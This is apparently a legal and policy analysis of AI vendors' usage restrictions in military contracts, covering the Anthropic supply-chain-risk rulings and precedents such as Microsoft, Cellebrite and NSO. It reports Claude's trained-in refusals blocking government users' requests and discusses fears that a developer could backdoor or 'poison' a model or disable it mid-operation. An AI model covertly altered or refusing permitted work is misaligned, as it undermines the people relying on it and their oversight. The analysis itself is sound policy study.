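The court made the government pay about $1.1 million in sanctions, partly for destroying evidence, and awarded 4DD $12.7 million of the more than $5 billion it had sought. The Federal Circuit set aside part of the award in July 2026. It held that the trial judge should not have reduced 4DD's bargaining position by assuming the Pentagon would later abandon the project. It also held that the government does not have to pay extra damages for willful infringement, as Wiley's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) explains. 4DD has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Lyskawa's *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* (2026).

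Neither case helps much with a hosted AI service, where the model stays on the vendor's or a cloud company's servers. An analyst sends a prompt and receives an answer without copying any part of the model. If the prompt breaks a usage restriction, the vendor has a contract claim but probably no copyright claim. Unlike Bitmanagement, however, the vendor has the technical ability to refuse the next request.

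A model installed on the government's own network is closer to the Navy's software, because someone has to copy it there and a computer copies it into memory to run it. A vendor would still face problems. The trial court in *4DD* awarded nothing for copies in memory. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 case about a computer game, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a license condition infringes copyright only if the condition relates to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, whereas a ban on surveillance concerns what the customer does with the model's answers. Courts also haven't settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, which an automated training process produces.

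### From a forbidden search to a judgment

Suppose an analyst runs a forbidden search on Monday, 4 January 2027, and the vendor learns of it the same day, which is optimistic. The dates below assume that the vendor needs four weeks to prepare its case, that the contracting officer refuses the claim on the last day allowed, and that the vendor goes to a judge a week later. For cases in the Court of Federal Claims, the dates also assume almost 38 months from filing to first judgment, as in *Bitmanagement*.

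| Step | Ordinary contract, large claim | Ordinary contract, claim of $100,000 or less | Other transaction agreement with no disputes clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden search | 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2027 |
| Claim to contracting officer | 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 | Not required |
| Officer refuses | 2 April 2027 | 2 April 2027 | Not applicable |
| Appeal or lawsuit | 9 April 2027 | 9 April 2027 | 1 February 2027 |
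| First ruling | Early June 2030 | 6 October 2027 | Late March 2030 |

A small claim is much faster. For disputes of $100,000 or less, the U.S. Code lets the contractor choose an accelerated procedure that a board must complete within 180 days "whenever possible". This suits a vendor that cares more about the restriction than the money. It could claim a modest sum and have a ruling on the forbidden use about nine months after it happened, though the board might miss its target, particularly if the evidence is classified.

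A case could also run past the 2030 dates. 4DD waited eight years from filing suit for its award, and CiyaSoft waited eight years from the sale for a ruling that the Army had broken its license. A vendor could get a decision sooner if both sides agreed on the facts and disputed only the meaning of the contract.

Under an other transaction agreement, the vendor's options depend almost entirely on what the parties wrote. According to Tillipman, the Pentagon's guide states that the Contract Disputes Act does not apply, though the parties can copy the Act's procedures into their agreement. If they wrote nothing about disputes, the vendor would probably sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and the government might first dispute the court's power to hear the case. If the vendor negotiated well, the agreement might let it suspend the offending account within 24 hours, so it could act on 5 January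 without going to court. If OpenAI's agreement is of this type, its unpublished terms could fall anywhere between these two cases.

### The government's powers

A vendor that complains may also lose the rest of its contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government can end an ordinary contract early even if the contractor is not at fault, a power known as termination for convenience. King & Spalding points out that the government can achieve much the same result by issuing a stop-work order, cutting off funding or declining to renew. The vendor generally gets paid for completed work but loses the profit it expected on the rest. LexBlog notes that ending a contract just to get a lower price is a breach. A vendor might argue that ending one to punish a complaint is also a breach, but it would have to prove that this was the government's motive.

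An agency that terminates a contract for convenience doesn't gain permission for the forbidden use, because termination also ends its license. An agency that bought a model as ordinary commercial software also can't simply order the vendor to drop a restriction, because the standard terms for commercial products allow changes only by written agreement. Under many other contracts, officials can order different work first and settle the price afterwards.

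The government might also argue that a new law or policy excuses it from keeping its promise. This is the sovereign acts defense, which protects the government from contract liability for acts that apply to the public generally. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, and the price fell while a government railroad embargo delayed delivery. The Supreme Court held that the government did not owe him for the loss because the embargo was a public and general act, not one aimed at his contract.

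The defense would not easily cover a broken usage restriction. Hegseth's January memorandum concerned the Pentagon's own AI contracts, so it was hardly a general act. In *Winstar*, the savings-institution case, the Supreme Court rejected the defense even for an act of Congress. A statute allowing more surveillance would probably not support the defense either, because the Pentagon could obey it and still keep its promise not to use one company's model for that surveillance. The defense would be stronger if a general emergency law made it impossible to honor the restriction.

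The Defense Production Act would be a more direct way to override a vendor. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of their other business. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. He blacklisted the company instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act can force a vendor to change its terms as well as its delivery schedule.

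The government put other pressure on Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. When he announced the supply-chain risk designation, Hegseth said Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. The military used Claude in its attack on Iran within hours of the ban, according to Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026).

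The Washington Post reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. Tillipman concludes from this that in national security work "termination may not be available". The Post attributed the claim to one unnamed person, and nobody tested it, because Anthropic did not order the military to stop and had offered to help it move to another supplier. But the claim is consistent with the threats Hegseth and Trump made openly.

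Anthropic had no way to turn off the installed copies of Claude, so the government could have kept running them without using its powers to compel the company. But it would have needed Anthropic's cooperation for repairs and new models. A vendor that hosts its own model, as OpenAI does, could cut off service the same day, so the government would have to use those powers much sooner.

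## When a vendor's control over its model counts as a security risk

A vendor that can alter its model or cut it off has a way to respond to a breach, but the Pentagon sees that power as a reason to exclude the vendor. Emil Michael made the case in a memorandum dated 2 March 2026. It is four pages long and, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the government's entire rationale for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Put in order, the argument has four steps:

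1. Troops must be able to rely on their tools during an operation.
2. A vendor that can disable, alter or withhold a model might do so because it objects to the operation.
3. A vendor that insists on restrictions beyond the law has shown that it might object strongly enough.
4. Such a vendor is therefore a supply-chain risk, and the secretary of defense may exclude it.

### Reliance during an operation

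Anthropic said Claude was not dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, but it never disputed that troops need dependable tools. In January, Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from knowing how its models fail, not from "second-guessing" how the Pentagon runs its operations.

But a supplier can give that warning without attaching a prohibition to it. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a fair point even when the vendor is honest. A commander who has planned around Claude may not know whether Anthropic would call part of the plan mass surveillance. But Anthropic's usage policy was only a contract term. If the company had objected, Claude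 would have kept working, and the commander would have faced a possible claim of breach later.

### Whether Anthropic could disable or alter Claude

Michael's memorandum made a much more serious charge than breach. It said Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change the model's behavior in the middle of a battle if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its lines. It said Claude could also "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In its account, the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors.

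Anthropic replied in sworn declarations that it cannot access, alter or shut down an installed model, and the government did not rebut this. An installed model also does not learn or degrade. Anthropic has to train a new model to change anything. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then test it on prompts resembling real work, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

The government changed its argument as this evidence came in. On 17 March Michael swore it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His declaration a week later discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

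The remaining fear, that Anthropic might "poison" a future model before delivering it, is harder to dismiss. Keeping a model on an isolated network doesn't protect against behavior its developer trained into it, and tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three D.C. Circuit judges raised this difficulty at the hearing in May, where Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box."

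Judge Lin replied that the government had offered no evidence that its own testing was inadequate, and had not claimed that its audit of Anthropic's existing software found anything wrong. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If opacity is the danger, the Pentagon faces the same danger with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

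Anthropic could have withheld its next model, as any supplier can when a contract ends, but it had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

### Whether insisting on restrictions shows a readiness to interfere

Since the technology did not set Anthropic apart, the government's case rested on "trust", which Judge Lin called the one factor unique to the company. Michael wrote that the risk grew in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for an approval role in operations, then became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and finally questioned the use of Claude in an operation its terms allowed. The insistence on terms and the press statements were public facts, but the evidence for the approval role and the questioning was thin, as earlier sections explain.

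A security official can reasonably worry about a vendor's motives without waiting for sabotage. Anthropic has said that dropping its two restrictions would betray its founding purpose, and people who feel that strongly sometimes act on it.

A company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign whatever the Pentagon wanted and keep quiet. Anthropic instead stated its objections openly during months of polite negotiation. Judge Lin called the step from those objections to sabotaged models an "inferential leap".

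The government's lawyers then told the court that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" a model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. This undercut the government's own argument, because accepting "all lawful uses" on 27 February would not have removed that risk, and it is hard to see how Anthropic became dangerous by refusing.

Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic in ways that were inconsistent with the memorandum. Two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael wrote that a deal was close. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defense. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was beginning to deploy it. The government submitted no evidence that it distinguished between trusting a supplier to find bugs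 and trusting it to help choose targets, though that distinction might be reasonable.

### Two statutes on supply-chain risk

The Pentagon used two laws, and whether a vendor with this much influence over its model is a "supply-chain risk" depends partly on which law is used.

Congress passed the older law, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers would slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" the system to spy on it or disrupt it. To exclude a supplier, the secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which measures the department considered.

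The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, so a government lawyer does not have to show that an American company is an adversary. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, says the act is rarely used and that the Pentagon chose it over winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

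### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Judge Lin decided the case under the older law. She also ruled on President Trump's order to every federal agency and on Hegseth's order that military contractors end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

She held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the text as covering covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had openly taken a position on a contract term. A technology vendor does not become a potential adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". If it did, the secretary could exclude any supplier he found difficult, and the limits Congress wrote into the law would have no effect.

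The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any, and his letters to Congress omitted the required explanation. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Judge Lin inferred that the paperwork was a pretext.

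The government had a practical objection that deserved more attention than it got. Ordinary procurement rules let the Pentagon stop buying from Anthropic, but Claude mostly reached it inside other companies' products. Judge Lin replied that existing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. However, the rule she quoted applies only to companies that the government has barred, suspended or proposed to bar, or that have been voluntarily excluded, and it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, so it might not have kept Claude out of Palantir's software. The Pentagon could probably have solved the problem by banning Claude in its next contract with Palantir, and the record contained no explanation of why that would have failed.

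On the First Amendment, Judge Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions, and then whether the government would have done the same without them. Hegseth denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael complained in a memorandum that it had "opted to publicly spat" with the department. Lin concluded that officials had bargained quietly with the company by email while publicly punishing it for its criticism.

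The government argued that it has more freedom to react to its contractors' speech than to other citizens' speech. Judge Lin accepted this argument for cases where an agency ends a contract. But barring a company from the whole government and ordering private firms to boycott it went well beyond ending a contract. At the July hearing, she asked whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not rule that out.

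She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before losing its right to compete for government work. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days earlier, on the Pentagon's listing of Hesai as a "Chinese military company". Notice would have mattered because the memorandum was wrong about how Claude works, and Anthropic could have corrected the mistake in a letter.

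Anthropic lost on some points. Judge Lin rejected its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. The Pentagon had already conceded that no statute supported the order to contractors.

Despite Anthropic's victory, the Pentagon could still choose another vendor. Judge Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her order did not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts. A vendor that refuses to drop a restriction may therefore lose the business, even if a court protects it from further punishment.

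### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, rejected Anthropic's arguments that the exclusion was arbitrary, unauthorized and unconstitutional. He wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the statute covers.

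His reasoning did not depend on Anthropic having access to an installed model. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it disapproves of, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas.

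This argument is better than the one in Michael's memorandum. A refusal that Anthropic trains into Claude is in every copy and needs no backdoor, so the finding that Anthropic lacks access does not answer the argument. But it is unclear how much the refusals prove. The ones the government stressed in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and came from the ordinary commercial model, and other developers' models also refuse requests. The designation rested on Michael's memorandum, which concentrated on sabotage.

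The majority's deference to the executive compensated for much of this. It acknowledged that there were risks to balance but wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance them. The same judges had signaled this approach in April, when they refused to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

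Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but he found no causal link between the two, writing that the "nub of this dispute was contractual." Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his timeline. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still awarded it an agreement in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It excluded Anthropic only after the company refused the contract term.

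The majority also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. The company later asked the Pentagon to reconsider. MLex reports that the Pentagon refused and that Anthropic complained it should have heard sooner.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorize the action, according to Reason. That would have settled the case in Anthropic's favor, so she did not address the First Amendment. Her conclusion is easy to defend from the text. "Manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in a list, and courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. Read that way, the 2018 act, like the older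 law, covers underhanded interference but not restrictions that a vendor discloses and the customer can test. The act's history may also support her. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words described different threats.

### How the two rulings can both stand

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
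|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Actions reviewed | Designation, government-wide ban, order to contractors | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Does the statute cover Anthropic? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government act because of speech? | Yes | No, because of a contract term |
| Was the notice adequate? | No | Yes |

The rulings are compatible as readings of the two statutes. A company can fail to qualify as an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system and still be a "person" who might "manipulate" a product. Setting aside the designation under one law does not cancel the other, and the Pentagon needs only one designation to keep Claude out of its systems.

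The First Amendment holdings conflict more directly, since both courts interpreted the same announcement by Hegseth. The timing doesn't show which court was right, because Anthropic's restrictions and its advocacy had both existed for years without trouble, and on 26 February it refused the contract term and criticized the Pentagon in the same public statement. The scope of the penalties is better evidence. Excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own systems is roughly what a department would do after failing to get a term it considered essential. But that failure doesn't explain banning Claude at the Treasury or telling a defense contractor it may not use Claude for its payroll. Katsas could therefore be right about the narrow action before him and Judge Lin right about the wider campaign, though each would probably reject the part of this conclusion that favors the other.

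Neither court decided, or had to decide, whether Anthropic could have sued to enforce its restrictions as contract terms if the Pentagon had broken one. Judge Lin described the usage policy to show that Anthropic had no technical control, and Katsas treated Anthropic's refusal to change it as the reason for the exclusion.

Both cases remain open. The D.C. Circuit had not answered Anthropic's request for a rehearing by 20 November, when Morse reviewed its record. Former defense secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. In California, the two sides agreed to pause the government's appeal of Judge Lin's March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it now has. The Ninth Circuit is free to disagree with the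 D.C. Circuit on the First Amendment, and a lasting split would make Supreme Court review more likely.

### The dilemma for vendors

Anthropic's best defense in court was that it could not monitor or alter Claude once the Pentagon had it. That also meant it could not check whether the Pentagon was following the restrictions. A vendor needs some form of access to check compliance, but if it has that access, it can no longer offer the evidence that persuaded Judge Lin.

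The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the vendor's position worse. If trained-in refusals and a dispute over terms are enough to make a vendor a supply-chain risk, giving up all access doesn't reliably protect the vendor, and it leaves the vendor unable to verify compliance with its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from one of the trade associations that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what the government may treat as a supply-chain risk.

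Read-only access seems to address the fear that a vendor might switch off a tool in the middle of a battle. The vendor would receive records of how the agency used the model but could not change or stop it.

Read-only access would not resolve the Pentagon's other concerns. The records would be a security problem, and both statutes mention surveillance of government systems as a harm to prevent. On Judge Lin's reading, access that the Pentagon had agreed to in a contract could hardly count as covert subversion. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, a secretary who came to distrust the vendor might persuade a court that the access was now a danger. The vendor would also keep its influence over training and future versions.

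Letting the vendor read the records might not build trust either. The vendor would find more uses to ask about, and Michael cited a single question about one operation as evidence of hostility. But a vendor with good records would not need to ask an integrator what had happened, which seems to be how that misunderstanding started. Much would depend on whether the contract said in advance what the vendor could ask and what it could do with the answer.

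### OpenAI as a counterexample

OpenAI's agreement is the best evidence that the Pentagon can accept a vendor that keeps access to its models. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud and claims full discretion over its safety controls, so it could presumably block a request or cut off service within hours. Michael's warning about a vendor disabling its technology during an operation applies much more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Yet OpenAI announced the agreement within hours of the Pentagon's move to exclude Anthropic.

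| Vendor | Limits on lawful uses | Control after delivery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two flat prohibitions | None | Designation |
| OpenAI | Mostly refer to existing law | Claims full discretion over safety controls | Agreement |
| Google, as reported | Statements of intent, with no veto | Must adjust filters when the government asks | Agreement |

In these three cases, the Pentagon's response varied with the vendor's terms rather than with its technical control. But three cases are not many, and Anthropic's differed in other ways, above all the public quarrel. Anthropic's supporters can argue that control was never the real concern, since the Pentagon accepted more control from a competitor. The Pentagon can reply that it can tolerate control by a vendor that has agreed to every lawful use, because such a vendor has less reason to use that control against its customer.

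OpenAI's controls may also be weaker than the company says. The contract section that might describe them is redacted. If the Pentagon can overrule or switch off the classifiers, it accepted very little risk by agreeing to them.

OpenAI's case therefore shows that the Pentagon doesn't always treat a vendor's access as a threat. The Pentagon isn't publicly known to have granted any vendor both access and restrictions stricter than the law, so the case doesn't show that a vendor can have both. Neither statute exempts a company because the Pentagon once accepted its controls. If OpenAI's classifiers blocked a search that the Pentagon's lawyers had approved, the majority's reasoning about built-in restrictions would apply to OpenAI too.

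## Cases in which suppliers have checked government customers

Suppliers of cloud storage, phone-hacking tools and weapons have dealt with government misuse for longer than AI developers have. Some have cut off a government they suspected of breaking their terms. In the best-documented cases, the supplier and the government customer were in different countries.

### Microsoft and the Israeli Ministry of Defense

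Microsoft's standard terms, which apply to Israel's Ministry of Defense, forbid using Microsoft technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In early 2025, employees and the press asked whether the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) reported in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

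On 6 August, journalists reported a use that Microsoft's review had missed. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. It reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The documents suggested that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes and justify arrests, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The military said it works with companies under legally supervised agreements. It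 later said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

The recordings were on Microsoft's own servers, so the blind spots it had described in May don't explain why it missed this. Its engineers had helped Unit 8200 design a separate area within Azure, and according to one internal document, the two teams were in daily contact. Microsoft said it had not known about any surveillance of civilians. An intelligence source said the unit was not supposed to tell staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what the data was, but that the staff could easily have guessed once they heard it was audio and too big for the army's servers.

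Headquarters may have known less than the local office. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli managers had been open about how the ministry used its systems. The head of the subsidiary and several managers in its governance department left in 2026. Microsoft declined to comment on the report. If Globes is right, people inside the company knew enough to suspect a breach, but the information did not reach those who enforced the terms.

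After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, to investigate again. The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that nobody had opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The business records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, and Smith said they supported "elements of" The Guardian's reporting. On 25 September, fifty days after the article appeared, he announced that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy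 commitments".

Microsoft acted on fairly limited evidence. Smith did not write that the ministry had broken the terms, although The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, citing The Guardian, reports that the company told Israeli officials that the ministry had. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been permitted, which in effect put the burden of proof on the customer. A supplier can do this if it runs the service and its contract lets it suspend an account on suspicion, but most US federal contractors have to keep working during a dispute. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that the outside review ended without anyone having looked at the data. Microsoft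 therefore never established what the ministry had stored.

The cutoff probably did not end the surveillance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces The Guardian's report that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. GeekWire reported that neither the military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian's questions.

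Microsoft continued to sell other services to the ministry. Globes estimated that by May 2026, Israeli defense units had moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. Both companies had agreed to build data centers in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. Globes also reports that people in the industry believe the two companies' contracts make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally. By enforcing its terms, Microsoft seems to have lost business to competitors with less power to enforce theirs.

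Microsoft has changed some of its procedures, although Covington's findings did not change after September. The company is strengthening its pre-contract reviews of national security work, and employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously. It is also examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. That could matter because an engineer with an Israeli clearance may be forbidden to tell headquarters what a project is for.

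### Cellebrite and Serbia

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, makes devices that unlock phones and copy their contents. Police must physically have the phone to use the device on it. Cellebrite licenses the devices only for lawful investigations and says the police must have a warrant or the owner's consent.

Norway paid for the Cellebrite equipment donated to Serbia's interior ministry, and UNOPS, a United Nations agency that manages projects and purchasing, ran the procurement. Norway's foreign ministry called the allegations of misuse "alarming" and said that such use would violate the purpose of its support. UNOPS replied that it had held an open competition and that the equipment had helped Serbia's forensic laboratories renew their accreditation. Neither response shows that anyone was checking whose phones the police unlocked.

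Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* made the allegations on 16 December 2024. Amnesty's technical staff had examined phones belonging to journalists and activists and found traces of Cellebrite's tools. In some cases, the Serbian authorities had unlocked a phone and then installed spyware on it. Cellebrite had assured Amnesty in October that it had "strict controls" to make sure customers used its technology appropriately. After the report came out, it promised to investigate.

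Nine days later, the authorities used the equipment on another activist's phone. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist* (2025) reconstructs the evening from the phone's logs. Plainclothes officers detained a 23-year-old student, who switched off his phone at 18:36 and handed it over at a Belgrade police station. Cellebrite's tool had full control of the phone by 20:28 and had unlocked the screen by 20:37. About twenty minutes later, someone tried to install an unknown app, which the phone seems to have blocked. Cellebrite was already investigating the Serbian authorities but had not disabled their equipment.

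On 25 February 2025, 71 days after Amnesty's report, Cellebrite (2024) updated its statement to say it had stopped "relevant customers" from using its products. It said it had taken "precise steps" to investigate each claim but did not describe them. The Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation's *Cellebrite suspends services to Serbia after confirming its technology was misused* (2025) claims that the company has access to its technology in Serbia. If so, Cellebrite may have been able to check Amnesty's findings against the devices' records, but nothing suggests it had found the abuse that way before Amnesty did.

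Cellebrite has responded differently to similar evidence from other countries. In early 2026, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that authorities in Jordan and Kenya had used the company's tools on activists. The group had found traces of an application signed with Cellebrite's digital certificates, which it considered a "high confidence" sign. Cellebrite's spokesman replied that "high confidence is not direct evidence" and that the Serbian case was not comparable (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools*). The company said it would immediately disable its tools after any substantiated abuse in Jordan, but it did not commit to investigating whether any had occurred.

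Cellebrite may have had better evidence about Serbia than it published. But a supplier that enforces its own terms decides how much proof it needs, and loses revenue whenever it finds the proof sufficient.

Ending a contract can achieve little once the customer has the equipment, as happened in Russia. Cellebrite canceled its Russian contracts in March 2021. According to Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite*, Russian authorities used its tools on the iPhone of the opposition activist Andrey Pivovarov around 17 June that year. The evidence is unusually strong because a Russian interior ministry report prepared for his prosecution names the Cellebrite products. Cancellation had stopped the updates, but the devices could work offline. Cellebrite claims in its license that it can disable them remotely, but earlier reporting suggested this function was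 missing or ineffective.

Cellebrite replied that any use in Russia after March 2021 was unauthorized and that its old hardware would not work on modern phones. It says it is moving all customers to subscriptions, with devices that "immediately stop working" when the license expires. A subscription gives the company more control, though a customer could still misuse the device until the expiry date. Resellers can also weaken that control. Citizen Lab cites reports that the authorities in Hong Kong continued to get Cellebrite's tools and updates from resellers after the company had officially withdrawn.

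### NSO Group's access to customer logs

NSO Group, also Israeli, sells government agencies spyware called Pegasus, which can infect a phone remotely. NSO's contracts limit its use to investigating serious crime and terrorism. NSO says it doesn't routinely see whom its customers target, but that Pegasus logs each customer's activity and customers must hand over the log if NSO investigates them. As NSO describes it, this right to check customers' use is stronger than any that Microsoft or Cellebrite has described.

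NSO said in a 2021 transparency report that it had cut off five customers since 2016, losing more than $100 million in revenue. Court papers unsealed in 2024 in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO put the number at ten. NSO has generally not named these customers or published their logs, so outsiders can't tell how many investigations ended with the customer keeping access, or whether the right customers lost it.

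One investigation became public through a family court case in London. On 5 August 2020, a senior NSO manager called Cherie Blair, a British lawyer who advised the company, to warn that someone might have used Pegasus on Princess Haya of Jordan and her lawyer. The princess was in a custody dispute with her former husband, the ruler of Dubai. The High Court found that his agents had carried out the hacking. NSO ended the contract. A Citizen Lab researcher had separately traced the attack and raised the alarm on the same day, so the princess would probably have found out anyway. But NSO warned her without waiting for a press report.

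NSO's controls did not prevent further abuse. In July 2021, news organizations working with Amnesty reported traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists in several countries. NSO disputed much of the reporting. *A Digital Prison* later documented Pegasus attacks on two Serbian think-tank activists and a protest organizer. The attempts on the think-tank activists took place in 2023, after NSO had published its account of how it investigated misuse.

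A log of Pegasus targets could show that a customer had attacked a particular phone number, but probably not whether the owner was a terrorism suspect. NSO would have to identify the owner or rely on the customer's explanation. Amnesty International objects that nobody can independently audit spyware of this kind, because it is designed to hide its traces and has unlimited access to the phone. The logs might give NSO some insight into how a customer uses Pegasus, but they don't allow an independent audit as long as only NSO and the customer can read them.

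NSO's claim that it has little involvement in how customers use its system is also in doubt. In its lawsuit against NSO, WhatsApp used testimony from NSO employees to argue that customers did little more than enter a phone number and that NSO's system did the rest. In December 2024, a US judge found NSO liable for hacking through WhatsApp's servers. A supplier that could be liable for its customers' actions has a reason to say it sees little of them, and perhaps to avoid monitoring them.

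### American inspections of exported weapons

The US government has more power over its customers than any of these companies has over theirs. When it sells weapons to another government, the buyer agrees to use them only for permitted purposes such as self-defense, not to transfer them without US consent, and to let American officials inspect them. The Arms Export Control Act requires the US government to monitor compliance. The Pentagon does this for government-to-government sales through its Golden Sentry program, and the State Department runs a separate program for commercial sales.

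The strictest checks apply to sensitive equipment that is easy to steal, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles and night-vision devices. Officials visit the storage sites, compare serial numbers with their database, and inspect the locks, guards and records. They normally repeat the serial number check every year.

The war in Ukraine made these checks much harder. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that the US had given Ukraine about $1.7 billion worth of equipment that required serial-number checks. As of June 2023, those checks were overdue or incomplete for about $1 billion of it, or 59 percent. The Pentagon had few staff in Ukraine, and they could not safely visit the front. It had changed its rules to let Ukrainian troops do some of the counting with handheld scanners.

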